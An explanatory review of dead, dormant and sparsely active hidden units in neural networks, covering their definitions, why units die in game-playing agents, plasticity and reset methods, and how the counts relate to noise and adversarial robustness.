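# Inactive units in neural networks: their effect on robustness, and what observed activity explains

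## Hidden units, the ways they can be inactive, and the meanings of robustness

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, built from small computing elements arranged in layers. An image classifier, for example, takes in pixel values and outputs a score for each class. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and their elements are called hidden units, or neurons. Training adjusts the numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. After training, many hidden units output zero much of the time, and some output zero on every input tested. Do these inactive units make a network less robust, make it more robust, or have no effect? And does recording which units are active help anyone build a more robust network?

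Part of the difficulty is verbal. "Dead", "dormant" and "inactive" mean different things in different papers, and so does "robust".

### What a hidden unit computes

A unit receives a list of numbers x, which are either the raw input or the outputs of the layer before. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and adds one more number, the bias b. The total, w·x + b, is the unit's input sum (the literature often says "pre-activation"). The unit then passes this sum through an activation function. The simplest one in wide use is the ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which keeps positive sums and turns everything else into zero:

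h = max(0, w·x + b)

Suppose a unit with weights 1 and 1 and a bias of −1.5 receives an image of two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. For the image (0.9, 0.8), the input sum and the output are both 0.2. For (0.4, 0.7), the sum is −0.4 and the output is 0. A unit fires, or is active, on an input when its output is above zero. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam, 2020) uses this convention for ReLU networks.

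The flat half of the ReLU also affects learning. Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient, the rate at which the network's error changes as that weight changes. Where the input sum is negative, a slight change in the unit's incoming weights leaves its output at zero, so the gradient is zero and training on that input doesn't adjust those weights. A unit can get stuck at zero this way, as often happens in game-playing agents.

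### Four conditions that go by similar names

The mildest condition is inactivity on a single input. The two-pixel unit, for example, is inactive on (0.4, 0.7) and active on (0.9, 0.8). This is normal, because if a unit were active on every input, it would always output its input sum unchanged and the ReLU would have no effect.

Now suppose a data set has 10,000 two-pixel images, and in each one the two brightnesses add up to 1.2 or less. The same unit, with the same weights, outputs zero on all of them, so it is dead on that data set. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) is one of many works to describe the "dying ReLU problem" as units that output zero for all inputs, but people usually measure only a sample. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) is more careful and labels such units "dead on X_S", where X_S is the sample. It adds that a high share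 of them, somewhere above 10 to 40%, may point to a problem in training or to a sample that doesn't represent the inputs well, though the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

Being dead on every possible input is a much stronger condition. If the unit's bias is −2 instead of −1.5, the brightest possible image, (1, 1), gives an input sum of exactly 0, so the unit can never fire. In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) call a unit "stably inactive" if it outputs zero on every valid input, and they stress the word "valid". The unit with bias −2 would fire on (2, 2), but that is not a valid image because brightness cannot exceed 1. Any unit in the first hidden layer with at least one nonzero weight would fire on some list of numbers, so whether it is stably inactive always depends on a stated range of inputs. For MNIST, a standard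 collection of handwritten digits, each input has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1.

Units in deeper layers are harder to check because their inputs depend on all the earlier layers. Serra and colleagues use optimisation to find the valid network input that makes a unit's input sum as large as possible. If that maximum is zero or less, the unit is dead for every valid input. Proving that a unit is dead is harder than refuting it, because a proof has to cover every valid input and a refutation needs only one that makes the unit fire. Their method handled networks with five hidden layers of 100 units, or two of 800, but they say that it does not apply to very large networks. In practice, then, calling a unit in a large language model "dead" will mean that it never fired on a sample of inputs.

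Units that look constant on a sample of images may change on others, and the 2021 paper measured how often this happens. It recorded which units in its classifiers were always off or always on across the training images. These made up about 32% of units on MNIST and 41 to 42% on two collections of small colour photographs. Between 0.6% and 1.2% of them took the other state on at least one of the separate test images. Test images come from the same source as training images, so this small share is a poor guide to images that someone has corrupted or altered on purpose.

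### Dormancy

A dormant unit need not be silent at all. The term comes from Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who studied networks that learn to play video games. They give each unit a score, which is its mean absolute output over a set of inputs, divided by the average of that quantity across the layer:

score of unit i = (mean of |hᵢ| over the inputs) ÷ (average of those means over all units in the layer)

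A unit is dormant at threshold τ if its score is τ or less. Consider a layer of four units, A, B, C and D, with mean outputs of 0, 0.01, 1.0 and 2.99. The means add up to 4.00, so the layer's average is 1.0, and the scores are again 0, 0.01, 1.0 and 2.99. With a threshold of 0.025, A and B are dormant and C and D are not. (By the formula, scores in a layer average 1. The paper's text has them summing to 1, which looks like a slip.)

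A and B have the same label, but A is dead on the data set, while B fires. Because the score is a mean, we can't use it to work out how B's activity is spread across inputs. B might output 0.01 on every input, or it might output 10 on one input in a thousand and zero on the rest. In the second case, B could well be the most active unit in the layer on those rare inputs. This difference could matter a lot for questions about rare or hostile inputs.

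A unit's score also depends on the other units in its layer. If C and D fall to 0.05 and 0.14 while A and B stay the same, the layer's average drops to 0.05 and B's score rises to 0.2. B is then no longer dormant, although its own activity hasn't changed.

Papers also use different thresholds. Sokar and colleagues use 0 for their initial analyses, which for ReLU units selects exactly those that are dead on the data, and 0.025 or 0.1 when they try to repair networks. *PRIME* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2026), which trains a controller for a team of simulated drones, uses 0.5, so a unit with half its layer's average output counts as dormant. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) cites Sokar and colleagues' 2023 paper for its measure but applies an absolute cut-off, such as 0.00001, without dividing by the layer's average. Under that rule, only A is dormant.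 Percentages of "dormant neurons" from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking how each paper defines the term.

Whether a unit counts as dormant also depends on the inputs. In the drone experiment, three drones share one network, and each feeds it observations from its own position. Qiu and colleagues found that in the layers that choose actions, 5 to 18% of units were dormant on some drones' observations but not on others'. They also found that many dormant units received sizeable gradients, so the optimiser was still changing them. In one layer, about 45% of units were dormant, but only about 17% had gradients near zero.

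This can't happen to a ReLU unit with a score of exactly 0. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) proves that such a unit's gradient is also zero, and proposes a score of the same form that uses gradients instead of outputs. When the activation score is above zero, the two scores can disagree, and a weakly active unit may still be learning.

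### When outputs are never exactly zero

Everything so far assumes the ReLU, which most current language models don't use. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) reports that the original transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, used ReLU, that the early models BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 used a smooth function called GELU, and that a gated design called SwiGLU is now widespread. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models with SwiGLU.

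GELU multiplies the input sum z by Φ(z), the probability that a random number from the standard normal distribution falls below z. *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) explains this using a unit that passes z along only if z exceeds a threshold. A threshold fixed at zero gives ReLU, and averaging the output over thresholds drawn from the standard normal distribution gives GELU. At z = −1, there is about a 16% chance that the threshold is lower than z, so the average output is about −0.16. SiLU, the function inside SwiGLU, has much the same shape but multiplies z by the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

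| Input sum z | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | −0.0000014 | −0.033 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 |

Apart from rounding, both smooth functions output exactly zero only when the input sum is exactly zero. SwiGLU computes a second weighted sum for each unit and multiplies it by the SiLU of the first, so the unit's output is close to zero when either factor is, but almost never exactly zero. In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 1.5 billion parameters with ReLU and with SiLU, and found that 94.8% of the activation function's outputs were exactly zero with ReLU, compared with 0.0002% with SiLU.

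The 94.8% figure mixes two conditions. In the ReLU model, a large fraction of units had input weights so close to zero that they were useless on any text. Lomeli and colleagues call these "dead neurons", another sense of the term, which refers to the weights rather than the outputs. When they trained with SiLU and switched to ReLU for the last 5% of training, the useless units disappeared, but about 80% of the outputs were still zero. Most of the zeros in that model therefore seem to come from units that are inactive on one piece of text and active on another.

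A model with smooth activation functions needs a cut-off below which a value counts as inactive. *Practical activation sparsity for quantized LLMs on personal devices* (2025) describes a common approach, in which engineers run about 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model and set a cut-off for each weight matrix. Treating every value below the cut-off as zero removes 40 to 50% of all values with little loss of accuracy.

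*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule that needs no such calibration. For each input, the rule keeps just enough of the largest values to make up a fraction p of the layer's total magnitude, and sets the rest to zero. Suppose the earlier numbers, 0, 0.01, 1.0 and 2.99, are the outputs of units A, B, C and D on a single token. With p at 0.99, the rule keeps C and D. With p at 0.7, it keeps only D, and C counts as inactive even though its output is 1.0. To choose between such settings, the researchers raise the share of zeros until the model retains only 99% of its original accuracy, and call that share the critical sparsity. "Inactive" then roughly describes a unit whose output is small enough that the model can do without it, even if that output isn't zero.

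No single test for inactivity suits every activation function. A unit with the tanh function, whose output lies between −1 and 1, can get stuck near 1 whatever the input. It then carries as little information as a dead unit, but a dormancy score would rate it as active because its output is large. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) therefore uses a separate test for each family of functions: whether the output is near ±1 for tanh, near zero for ReLU, or small relative to the batch of inputs for smooth functions like SiLU.

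### What "robust" can mean

Noise robustness is how well a network maintains its accuracy when its inputs or training labels are randomly corrupted. A photograph might have grain or blur, for example, or some of the cat pictures in the training set might be labeled "dog". For inputs, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) defines it as the probability that the network f still gives an image x its correct label y after a corruption c is applied, averaged over corruptions drawn at random from a set C.

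corruption robustness = average over c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y )

The benchmark contains 75 corruptions, counting five levels of severity for each type.

Adversarial robustness replaces the average with the worst case. An attacker who knows the network looks for a small change δ, no larger than some limit ε, that makes it fail, and the network gets credit for an image only if no such change exists:

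adversarial robustness = P( f(x + δ) = y for every δ of size at most ε )

Researchers usually estimate this by running several known attacks. The result is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed where those failed. Adversarial training is the most direct countermeasure. At each step of training, the engineer alters the inputs to cause errors and trains the network to give the right answer anyway.

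*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) cites proofs that a network can withstand random noise and still fail under an adversarial attack. The effect on a single unit illustrates why. Say the unit has 784 input pixels with weights of size 0.05, some positive and some negative, and every pixel changes by 0.1 up or down (ignoring the limits on brightness). If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the input sum moves by about 0.05 × 0.1 × √784, or 0.14. If an attacker matches each direction to the sign of the weight, the changes add up, and the sum moves by 0.05 × 0.1 × 784, or 3.92, which is 28 times as far. A unit with an input sum of −1 would almost certainly stay inactive under the noise, but the attacker could activate it.

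A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted during training that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small sticker on a road sign. Robustness here means the network behaves properly even when the trigger is present, or that a defender can find and remove the planted behaviour. A backdoor attacker acts during training, whereas adversarial inputs target a finished model. The attack taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, classifies tampering with what a model learns from as poisoning and adversarial inputs as evasion.

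Another kind of robustness is the ability to keep learning when the data or the task changes, even if nothing is wrong with any single input. Researchers call this ability plasticity. A network may score well now but have already lost most of its plasticity, and Qiu and colleagues point out that ordinary reward and loss curves may not show the decline.

### The deletion argument

With these definitions a good part of the question answers itself. Suppose a unit outputs zero on every valid input. The next layer multiplies that zero by a weight and adds the result, still zero, to its own input sums. Remove the unit and every later number stays the same. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam prove this as part of a theorem about an algorithm that shrinks ReLU networks: the smaller network gives the same output as the original on every input in the stated range. (The theorem also covers a unit with zero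 weights and a positive bias, whose output is constant but not zero. The algorithm deletes the unit and adds its contribution to the biases of the next layer.)

Noise robustness, adversarial robustness and a trained network's response to a backdoor trigger depend only on the function the network computes from inputs to outputs. Two networks that compute the same function are therefore equally robust in all these respects, and a unit that is dead on every possible input can't make a trained network more or less robust by being there. The unit's death can affect robustness only through training, which might have arrived at a different function, better or worse, if the unit had stayed alive.

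In the 2020 experiments, the number of units the algorithm removed depended on how strongly training penalized large weights. It found no units to remove in 93 small MNIST networks trained without a penalty. With a penalty, in networks with two layers of 100 units, it removed on average about 19 units from one layer and 11 from the other, and accuracy was slightly higher than without the penalty (98.14% against 98.00%). A penalty five times as strong raised the removals to about 37 and 25 and lowered accuracy to 97.14%. These counts are upper limits on the number of dead units, because some of the removed units were always on and the algorithm merged them into others. At least in this small setting, units that never fire seem compatible with good accuracy on clean images, though the experiment did not measure robustness.

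The argument holds only within the stated range of inputs. The unit with weights 1 and 1 and bias −2 is dead for brightnesses up to 1, but if random noise pushes a pixel to 1.1 and the value isn't clipped, the image (1.1, 1.0) makes it fire. The argument also doesn't extend to continued learning, which depends on the weights as well as on the present function. Further training changes the earlier layers and therefore the inputs to a dead unit deeper in the network, so the unit may become active again, which would be impossible if it had been deleted.

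The most important limit is that some units are dead only on the tested data. Deleting one is guaranteed to preserve the network's outputs on that data, but not on other inputs. The unit may still fire on inputs that matter for robustness, such as a blurred photograph, an image that an attacker has altered, or a backdoor's trigger. Deleting it could then remove a weakness or a safeguard. Deleting a dormant unit like B may change the outputs even on the tested data, since B fires on some of it.

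### Observing a unit and intervening on it

Researchers can study inactive units and their effect on robustness in two ways. The first is observation, which means feeding inputs to the network and recording what its units output. Counts of dead units, dormancy scores and lists of the units that fire on a given sentence are all observations. A list of active units can be hard to interpret because a network may represent more features than it has units, so that features share units (superposition). Researchers often respond by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few learned features, in the hope that each feature has a clearer meaning than a unit does. Recording which of those features are active is still observation.

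Intervening on a unit means changing its output or removing it, then seeing how the rest of the network responds. The usual form is ablation, which sets the output to zero or to another fixed value such as the unit's average. Sokar and colleagues used both observation and intervention with their game-playing agents. They counted dormant units during training, and in a separate experiment they removed each unit found dormant, which did not lower the agent's score. Szatkowski and colleagues likewise measured how small many values were, then set the small ones to zero and tested the model again.

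Setting a ReLU unit to zero has no effect on an input where it already outputs zero. To learn how the unit would affect the network if it were active, an experimenter has to make its output positive, either by setting the value directly or by finding an input that activates the unit.

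## Game-playing agents: why units die and what their number measures

Units often die in large numbers in networks that learn to play video games, and several groups have tried to find out why. The cause matters because a count of dead units could serve as a warning if units die when something has gone wrong in the network. But the count isn't much use for judging how the network will perform under new conditions if they die because the game has a bright background.

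These networks learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The agent receives an image of the screen, chooses an action and collects points, and training adjusts its network so that it collects more points.

### How a unit dies

A single training step can kill a unit. If the two-pixel unit with weights 1 and 1 has a bias of −1 and is trained on images whose brightnesses add up to 1.2 or less, its input sum is at most 0.2, and it fires only on the brightest images. If one step then lowers both weights and the bias by 0.1, the largest input sum becomes 0.9 × 1.2 − 1.1, or −0.02, so the unit outputs zero on every image in the set. The gradient for its incoming weights is then zero, and so is the gradient for its outgoing weights, since each outgoing weight multiplies an output of zero. Plain gradient descent therefore doesn't change these weights, and the unit still outputs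 zero at the next step.

The inactive unit can still become active again if a new kind of input arrives. For the input (0.9, 0.8), its input sum is 0.43, so it fires and can learn again. A unit deeper in the network can also become active again when earlier layers change and send it different inputs.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested something close to this second way for a dead unit to revive. A sparse autoencoder has a shared bias that shifts the inputs of all its units. On artificial data, units that began with a negative input sum on every input revived slowly as training moved the shared bias. When the researchers froze that bias, the same units stayed dead for the whole run.

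### Networks that are dead before training

Lu, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *Dying ReLU and Initialization*, studied the extreme case, in which a whole network gives the same output for every input before training has even begun. They call such a network "born dead". Training starts from random weights that are usually as likely to be negative as positive, so on any one input a unit has an even chance of being off. In a layer of N units, all of them are off together with probability (1/2)ᴺ, and when that happens no information about the input gets past the layer. Every extra layer adds another chance of this. For a network of L layers, of which L − 1 are hidden and have N units each, they prove that

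P(born dead) ≤ 1 − (1 − (1/2)ᴺ)ᴸ⁻¹

With ten layers and three units per layer, the bound is 70%, and Lu and colleagues put the actual probability at about 60%. With ten units per layer, the probability is below 1%. For any fixed width, the probability approaches 1 as depth grows. With any gradient-based training, a network that is born dead can only learn a constant, which for squared error is the average of the targets.

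This result is about narrow, very deep networks. For a layer of 64 units, the chance that all are off on a given input is about one in 18 quintillion. Agents with layers of that size lose many units but not all at once, so something else must explain the losses.

### Inputs that lie far from zero

Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, looked for that explanation in agents that play Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The agent receives four greyscale frames at a time, and three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, turn them into 3,136 numbers. Norton kept the weights of these three layers (the encoder) at their random starting values and trained only the later layers, the first of which has 64 ReLU units. Agents built this way learn slowly, but they are convenient to study because the same frames always produce the same inputs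 to the first trained layer. Norton could therefore measure those inputs before training, alter them, and count the live units after training.

The number of live units depended most clearly on a quantity that Norton calls the offset. Each screen corresponds to a point with 3,136 coordinates, and the screens of a whole game form a cloud of points. The offset is the distance from zero to the centre of the cloud, divided by the cloud's spread:

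offset = length of the mean input ÷ √(sum of the variances of the inputs)

A ReLU unit's weights and bias define a flat boundary through this space, and the unit fires only for points on one side of it. A randomly placed boundary usually cuts through the cloud if the cloud surrounds zero, but usually misses it if the cloud is small and far from zero. When the boundary misses the cloud, the unit is either on for every screen or off for every screen.

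An idealised calculation gives a sense of the sizes involved. (It is an illustration and not a model of any real agent.) Give a unit zero bias and random weights, and feed it Gaussian inputs that vary equally in all directions. Its input sum has a constant part, which depends on how the weights line up with the mean input, and a part that varies from input to input. Across many such units the constant part also follows a Gaussian distribution, and its standard deviation is the offset times that of the varying part. A unit whose constant part lies three standard deviations below zero fires on only about one input in 700. So, with Φ again standing for the normal probability,

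P(off for nearly all inputs) ≈ Φ(−3 ÷ offset)

Simon and colleagues derived a formula of the same form, Φ(−C ÷ offset), for the share of units that are dead at the start of training. Their C is about 4.26 instead of 3 because they count a unit as dead only if it is off on all of 100,000 inputs, and the most extreme of 100,000 Gaussian values lies about 4.26 standard deviations from the mean. The table applies both versions to offsets that Norton measured. The offsets for the games are medians over 24 random encoders.

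| Inputs | Offset | Off for nearly all inputs | Off for all of 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of the language model GPT-2 | 0.9 | 0.04% | 0.0001% |
| Space Invaders | 1.34 | 1.3% | 0.07% |
| Breakout | 2.90 | 15% | 7% |
| Pong | 27.5 | 46% | 44% |

Simon and colleagues computed the offset for 454 combinations of model and layer. Its rank correlation with the share of units that were dead at the start was 0.82, even though real inputs aren't evenly spread Gaussians. The formula sometimes predicted too many dead units, because real data contain more extreme inputs than a Gaussian does, and these occasionally switch a unit on.

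Neither version can exceed 50%, since a random boundary that misses the cloud is as likely to leave the unit always on as always off. But the Pong agents ended training with more than 90% of the layer dead. Even in Space Invaders, where the table predicts almost no deaths at the start, 31% to 45% of the units were dead at the end. If the agents' starting weights were anything like those in the calculation, many units must have died after training began. Norton doesn't report how many of the agents' dead units were dead at the start and how many died during training, but does report this for sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2. At four and eight times the normal offset, most of the units that ended up dead had been alive at the start, and most of the deaths came within the first 50 training steps.

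### Changing the offset on purpose

Pong has a large offset because its background is bright and hardly anything on the screen moves. Only about 6% of its pixel values change noticeably, compared with about 32% in Space Invaders, whose background is dark. A random encoder leaves the offset roughly unchanged because its filters act in the same way on the average picture and on departures from it. Norton gives a formula that uses a sample of inputs and the layer sizes to predict the typical offset after a random encoder. Its predictions were within 25% of the measured median in all 44 conditions tested.

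In an earlier study, Norton concluded that the number of live units measures how complex a game is. Pong agents kept 1 to 11 of their 64 units live, Breakout agents 15 to 21, and Space Invaders agents 35 to 44. But the offsets also fall from Pong to Breakout to Space Invaders, so they could also explain the counts. The new experiments change the offset while keeping the game the same.

In Pong, Norton computed the average screen and subtracted it from every screen before the encoder. The offset fell from 23–33 to about 0.7, and the number of live units rose from 3–6 to 59–63. A unit counts as alive here if its input sum is positive on at least 1% of a fixed set of screens. Subtracting the average screen also changes what the encoder receives, so in another test Norton left the screens unchanged and added a fixed list of numbers to the encoder's output. With this method, 56 to 63 units were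 alive when the addition lowered the offset, but only 2 or 3 were when it raised the offset.

In Breakout, raising the offset killed most of the units that otherwise survived. The six unaltered agents ended with 15 to 21 live units. The 24 agents with raised offsets had medians between 0 and 2, and none kept as many as 15. The average score during training also fell, from about 21 points to about 2. The rank correlation between offset and live units was −0.75, short of the −0.8 that Norton had set in advance as a pass. Norton had also expected a sudden drop at one particular offset, but the decline was gradual.

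A more serious problem is that all these changes, except those in the sparse autoencoders, also altered the overall size of the inputs. Larger inputs let each training step move a unit further, so size could account for some of the deaths. In the sparse autoencoders, Norton held the size constant, and the share of dead units still rose from 0.2% at the normal offset to 99.1% at eight times that offset. Norton also cites a 2024 paper in which Lyle and colleagues found that subtracting the mean does little against dead units and that the benefit of layer normalisation (rescaling a layer's values for each input) comes from the rescaling. Norton's own results with image classifiers don't settle the disagreement. Subtracting the mean saved 170 or more of 256 units, but layer normalisation just before the ReLU kept nearly all of them alive.

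### How far one step can move a unit

The other influence Norton proposes is the step size, meaning how far one training step can shift a unit's input sum. The agents train with Adam, which changes each weight by at most about the learning rate, here 0.00025, per step. Early in training, the changes to a unit's weights tend to push its input sum in the same direction, so they add up. With inputs of around 1, one step can shift the input sum of a unit with 3,136 inputs by about 0.78, compared with about 0.016 for a unit in the next layer, which has only 64 inputs.

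In Breakout the layer with 3,136 inputs did lose more units, a median of 75% compared with 27% in the next layer. But the order reverses under some stricter rules for counting a unit as alive, and Norton points to a rival explanation, based on weights drifting negative, that predicts the same order. A more direct test divided the first layer's learning rate by 49. Between 36 and 46 units then survived in Breakout, compared with 9 to 26 at the usual rate, but these agents scored lower than every agent at the usual rate. This shows that the number of surviving units can increase without producing a better player. It doesn't prove that the extra units were useless, because a smaller learning rate may slow learning by itself.

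### Live units and skill

In Pong, live units and fast learning went together. With the encoder frozen and the screens unaltered, no agent reached a training score of 18 (the maximum is 21) within 50 million steps (one action each). With the encoder still frozen but the average screen subtracted, all 18 runs reached that score in under 5 million steps, about as fast as agents with a fully trained encoder on unaltered screens. The random encoder's output on unaltered screens still contained the information needed to play. Norton could calculate the positions of the ball and paddles from it fairly accurately with simple weighted sums. This is consistent with the problem being in the layer after the encoder, but it doesn't test that directly.

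Breakout was an exception. Subtracting the average screen left 30 to 37 units alive instead of 9 to 26, but changed the average training score by less than the variation between repeated runs of the same agent. The agents did reach a score of 10 three to five times sooner. Agents with a trained encoder still finished about 200 points ahead, on average, of those with a frozen random encoder, with or without the subtraction. Some of the offset remains in Breakout after the subtraction, and Norton doesn't know whether that or something else about a random encoder holds the agents back.

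A network can also do well with very few live units. Pong agents in Norton's earlier study finished with scores between +16 and +20 with only 3 to 8 of their 64 units alive, although they took 100 to 200 million steps to reach those scores. In an image classifier, raising the offset cut the number of live units from 58 to 19 of 64, while accuracy rose from 92.8% to 96.4%.

The task affects how many units survive, but not consistently. When Norton made a classification task harder without changing the images, fewer units survived in all 15 pairs of classifiers. With a different kind of output layer, going from 2 classes to 32 raised the number of surviving units from 10 to 50. The count therefore can't be used to measure difficulty, and Norton withdraws the earlier claim.

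These results come from one preprint on small networks and three games, mostly with one run per encoder and setting. Norton also tried to check that the agent was using the units counted as alive, by silencing them and letting it play again. That check failed in three experiments, and Norton didn't run it on the Pong agents. Still, the large Pong effect appeared in all six encoders, and changing the offset in two different ways moved the count as predicted. It seems safe to conclude that a dead-unit count can change greatly for reasons unrelated to what playing the game requires.

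### Moving targets and the loss of plasticity

Researchers usually connect dead units in agents with one form of robustness: plasticity, the ability to keep learning. Sokar and colleagues trained the whole network, including the encoder, and found that the share of dead units rose steadily during training. They suspected that the cause was the agent's changing training targets. Their type of agent learns to predict future points, and its targets keep changing because they depend partly on its own earlier predictions.

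To test this, they first trained a classifier on small photographs. The share of dead units fell over time when the labels stayed fixed, but rose when they reshuffled the labels periodically, with a jump at each reshuffle. They then trained agents on a fixed collection of recorded play, so that the inputs no longer depended on what the agent did, and units kept dying. When they also replaced the changing targets with fixed random ones, the share of dead units fell. Changing targets therefore seem to matter more than changing inputs.

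This is consistent with the offset explanation, because a trained encoder can change the inputs it sends on. In Norton's Pong agents with trained encoders, the offset fell from between 24 and 34 to about 0.4. The number of live units dropped to between 16 and 23 early on and later recovered to 63 or 64. Norton didn't test whether the falling offset caused the recovery, but a recovery is what one would expect if earlier layers can bring dead units back. In Sokar and colleagues' agents, however, units that became dormant mostly stayed dormant.

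They also tested plasticity directly by training an agent with many dead units to imitate a better agent, and training a fresh network to do the same. The fresh network kept improving while the old one got worse. An old network differs from a fresh one in many ways besides its dead units, so this comparison can't show that the dead units caused the difference.

At regular intervals, Sokar and colleagues' remedy, ReDo, gives each dormant unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. If the unit was dead, this doesn't immediately change the network's output, but the unit can fire again and become useful through training. When the researchers made the agent take many training steps per move, its performance collapsed without ReDo, but with ReDo it gained from the extra training. They had already found that deleting the dormant units didn't hurt the agent's performance,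 so the harm seems to come from losing the learning those units could have done.

Resetting units can also help when they aren't dead. Dohare and colleagues used a method called Continual Backprop in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). According to Jin and Li's *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks* (2026), the method resets units at a fixed rate, choosing those with the lowest estimated usefulness among units that have existed for some time. The estimate uses a unit's activity and outgoing weights.

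Jin and Li's experiments also tested whether it matters which units are replaced. They trained image classifiers on 800 tasks in a row, each with the pixels scrambled in a new order, while a rule removed little-used units and split well-used ones in two. With the Adam optimizer, accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.2%, while the accuracy of ordinary networks of similar size fell to about 91%. When they made the same number of changes to randomly chosen units, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 92.8%, so the choice of units mattered on these tasks. On another sequence, in which familiar material kept returning, random replacement produced much of the gain. Some of the benefit of resetting may therefore come from a supply of fresh units.

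According to Norton's review of earlier work, Lyle and colleagues showed in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (2023) that the number of dead units doesn't reliably predict how much plasticity a network has lost, and they later argued that the loss can have several independent causes. Norton also lists four other papers, from 2024 and 2026, in which the number of dormant units and an agent's performance don't change together.

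### Measuring gradients instead

*Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* proposes measuring whether a unit can still learn, instead of measuring its output, with a gradient-based score called GraMa. It argues that output-based scores are unreliable in newer network designs. Some of these networks add several branches together before the activation function, which hides what each branch contributed. Others use activation functions under which a unit with a small output still learns. Normalisation layers rescale outputs, so their size is less informative about any single unit.

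The researchers examined a network with branches and normalisation that controls a simulated walking dog. ReDo missed units with very small gradients and reset many with large ones. Resetting by gradient scored better than ReDo on four difficult control tasks. It also did better in deeper versions of the network, where ReDo helped little and sometimes hurt performance. In plain ReLU networks the two methods did about equally well. In one of these comparisons, which followed Dohare and colleagues' setup, a classifier received a new category of images every 15 passes through its data. Its accuracy fell as its share of inactive units grew, and both kinds of reset raised accuracy.

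The evidence for the gradient score is encouraging, but most comparisons use only three or four runs per method. With the tanh activation function, the share of inactive units kept rising slowly even with gradient-based resets, and the researchers leave the reason open. Both scores are also averages, so a unit that is useful only for rare inputs could score low on either, and a reset would then erase what it has learned.

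### Silent units as a reserve

Jin and Li tested this risk by training classifiers with three hidden layers of 300 units on five kinds of images, then continuing with fewer kinds. Handwritten digits and letters remained common, old-style Japanese characters appeared in one task out of twenty, and the other two kinds never returned. From then on, a rule estimated how much each unit contributed to the units above it, and the units in each layer competed for a fixed total.

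In one version of the experiment, original units whose share stayed low died and their weights were lost. In the other, the rule stored their weights but left the units out of the computation. (Jin and Li call these stored units "dormant", a word Sokar and colleagues use for units with low average output.) Every 100 updates, the rule calculated the share each stored unit would receive if it returned, and restored the unit if that share reached the layer's average.

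Setting units aside preserved more of the rare knowledge than letting them die. With Adam, accuracy on the Japanese characters late in training was 3.8 and 4.6 percentage points higher for the two network sizes tested, and with plain gradient descent it was 1.2 and 2.2 points higher. Accuracy on the common images hardly changed. With Adam, a task with Japanese characters reactivated 122 to 151 units, compared with 3 to 8 for a task with common images, although the rule had no information about which task was running.

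Before narrowing the supply, Jin and Li had silenced each unit to see which images it mattered for. In the version where units died, with Adam and the larger network, within 100 tasks the rule removed 98% of the units that had mattered for no images and 44% of those that had mattered for the common images. Low current activity alone therefore doesn't distinguish idle units from useful ones.

The reserve is far from perfect, since between 36% and 58% of the woken units had fallen below the threshold again by the end of a protected period. The networks are small, each comparison rests on five runs, and Jin and Li compared their method only with ordinary networks, not with ReDo or Continual Backprop. An ordinary network trained with plain gradient descent also did not need a reserve. Its accuracy on the rare characters fell only from 88.7% to 87.8%, even though 60% of the units in its second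 hidden layer were inactive on test images. With Adam, 94% of the units in that layer were inactive, and accuracy on the rare characters fell from 87.3% to 72.4%. Jin and Li have no tested explanation for the difference between the two optimisers.

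## Networks forced to keep most units off: random noise and deliberate attack

In Jin and Li's classifiers, the Adam optimiser left more units inactive than plain gradient descent did. Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, found the same tendency in parts of two standard image classifiers. They mainly studied transformers, which are usually trained with Adam or a variant of it. In a trained transformer with ReLU units, only a few percent of a layer's units fire on any one input, although the network isn't explicitly trained to do this. When Li and colleagues capped the number of active units, the network became somewhat more robust to random noise. Other researchers had hoped that a similar cap would stop deliberate attacks, but it mostly didn't.

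### Few active units, but no dead ones

Li and colleagues studied T5-Base, a language model that learns to fill in missing stretches of text, and ViT-B16, an image classifier that cuts each picture into small squares. The hidden layers they examined have 3,072 units each. They replaced ViT's usual activation function, GELU, with ReLU so they could count exact zeros. The change lowered accuracy on a 21,000-class task only from 47.78% to 47.58%.

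Before training, about half the units are active on any input. After training, an average of 3.0% were active in T5-Base and 6.3% in ViT-B16, or roughly 90 and 190 units per layer for each token or image patch. The share varies widely between layers, from 1.1% to 12.0% in one T5 run.

To check whether these figures came from a small group of units that always fire and a large group that never do, the researchers ran 409,600 tokens through the first such layer of a trained T5. About 93.5% of the units fired on less than a tenth of the tokens, but none were dead, and even the least active fired on about 0.001% of the tokens, or around four. The other layers looked similar. The deletion argument therefore doesn't apply here, since removing any of these units would change what the layer computes for some text.

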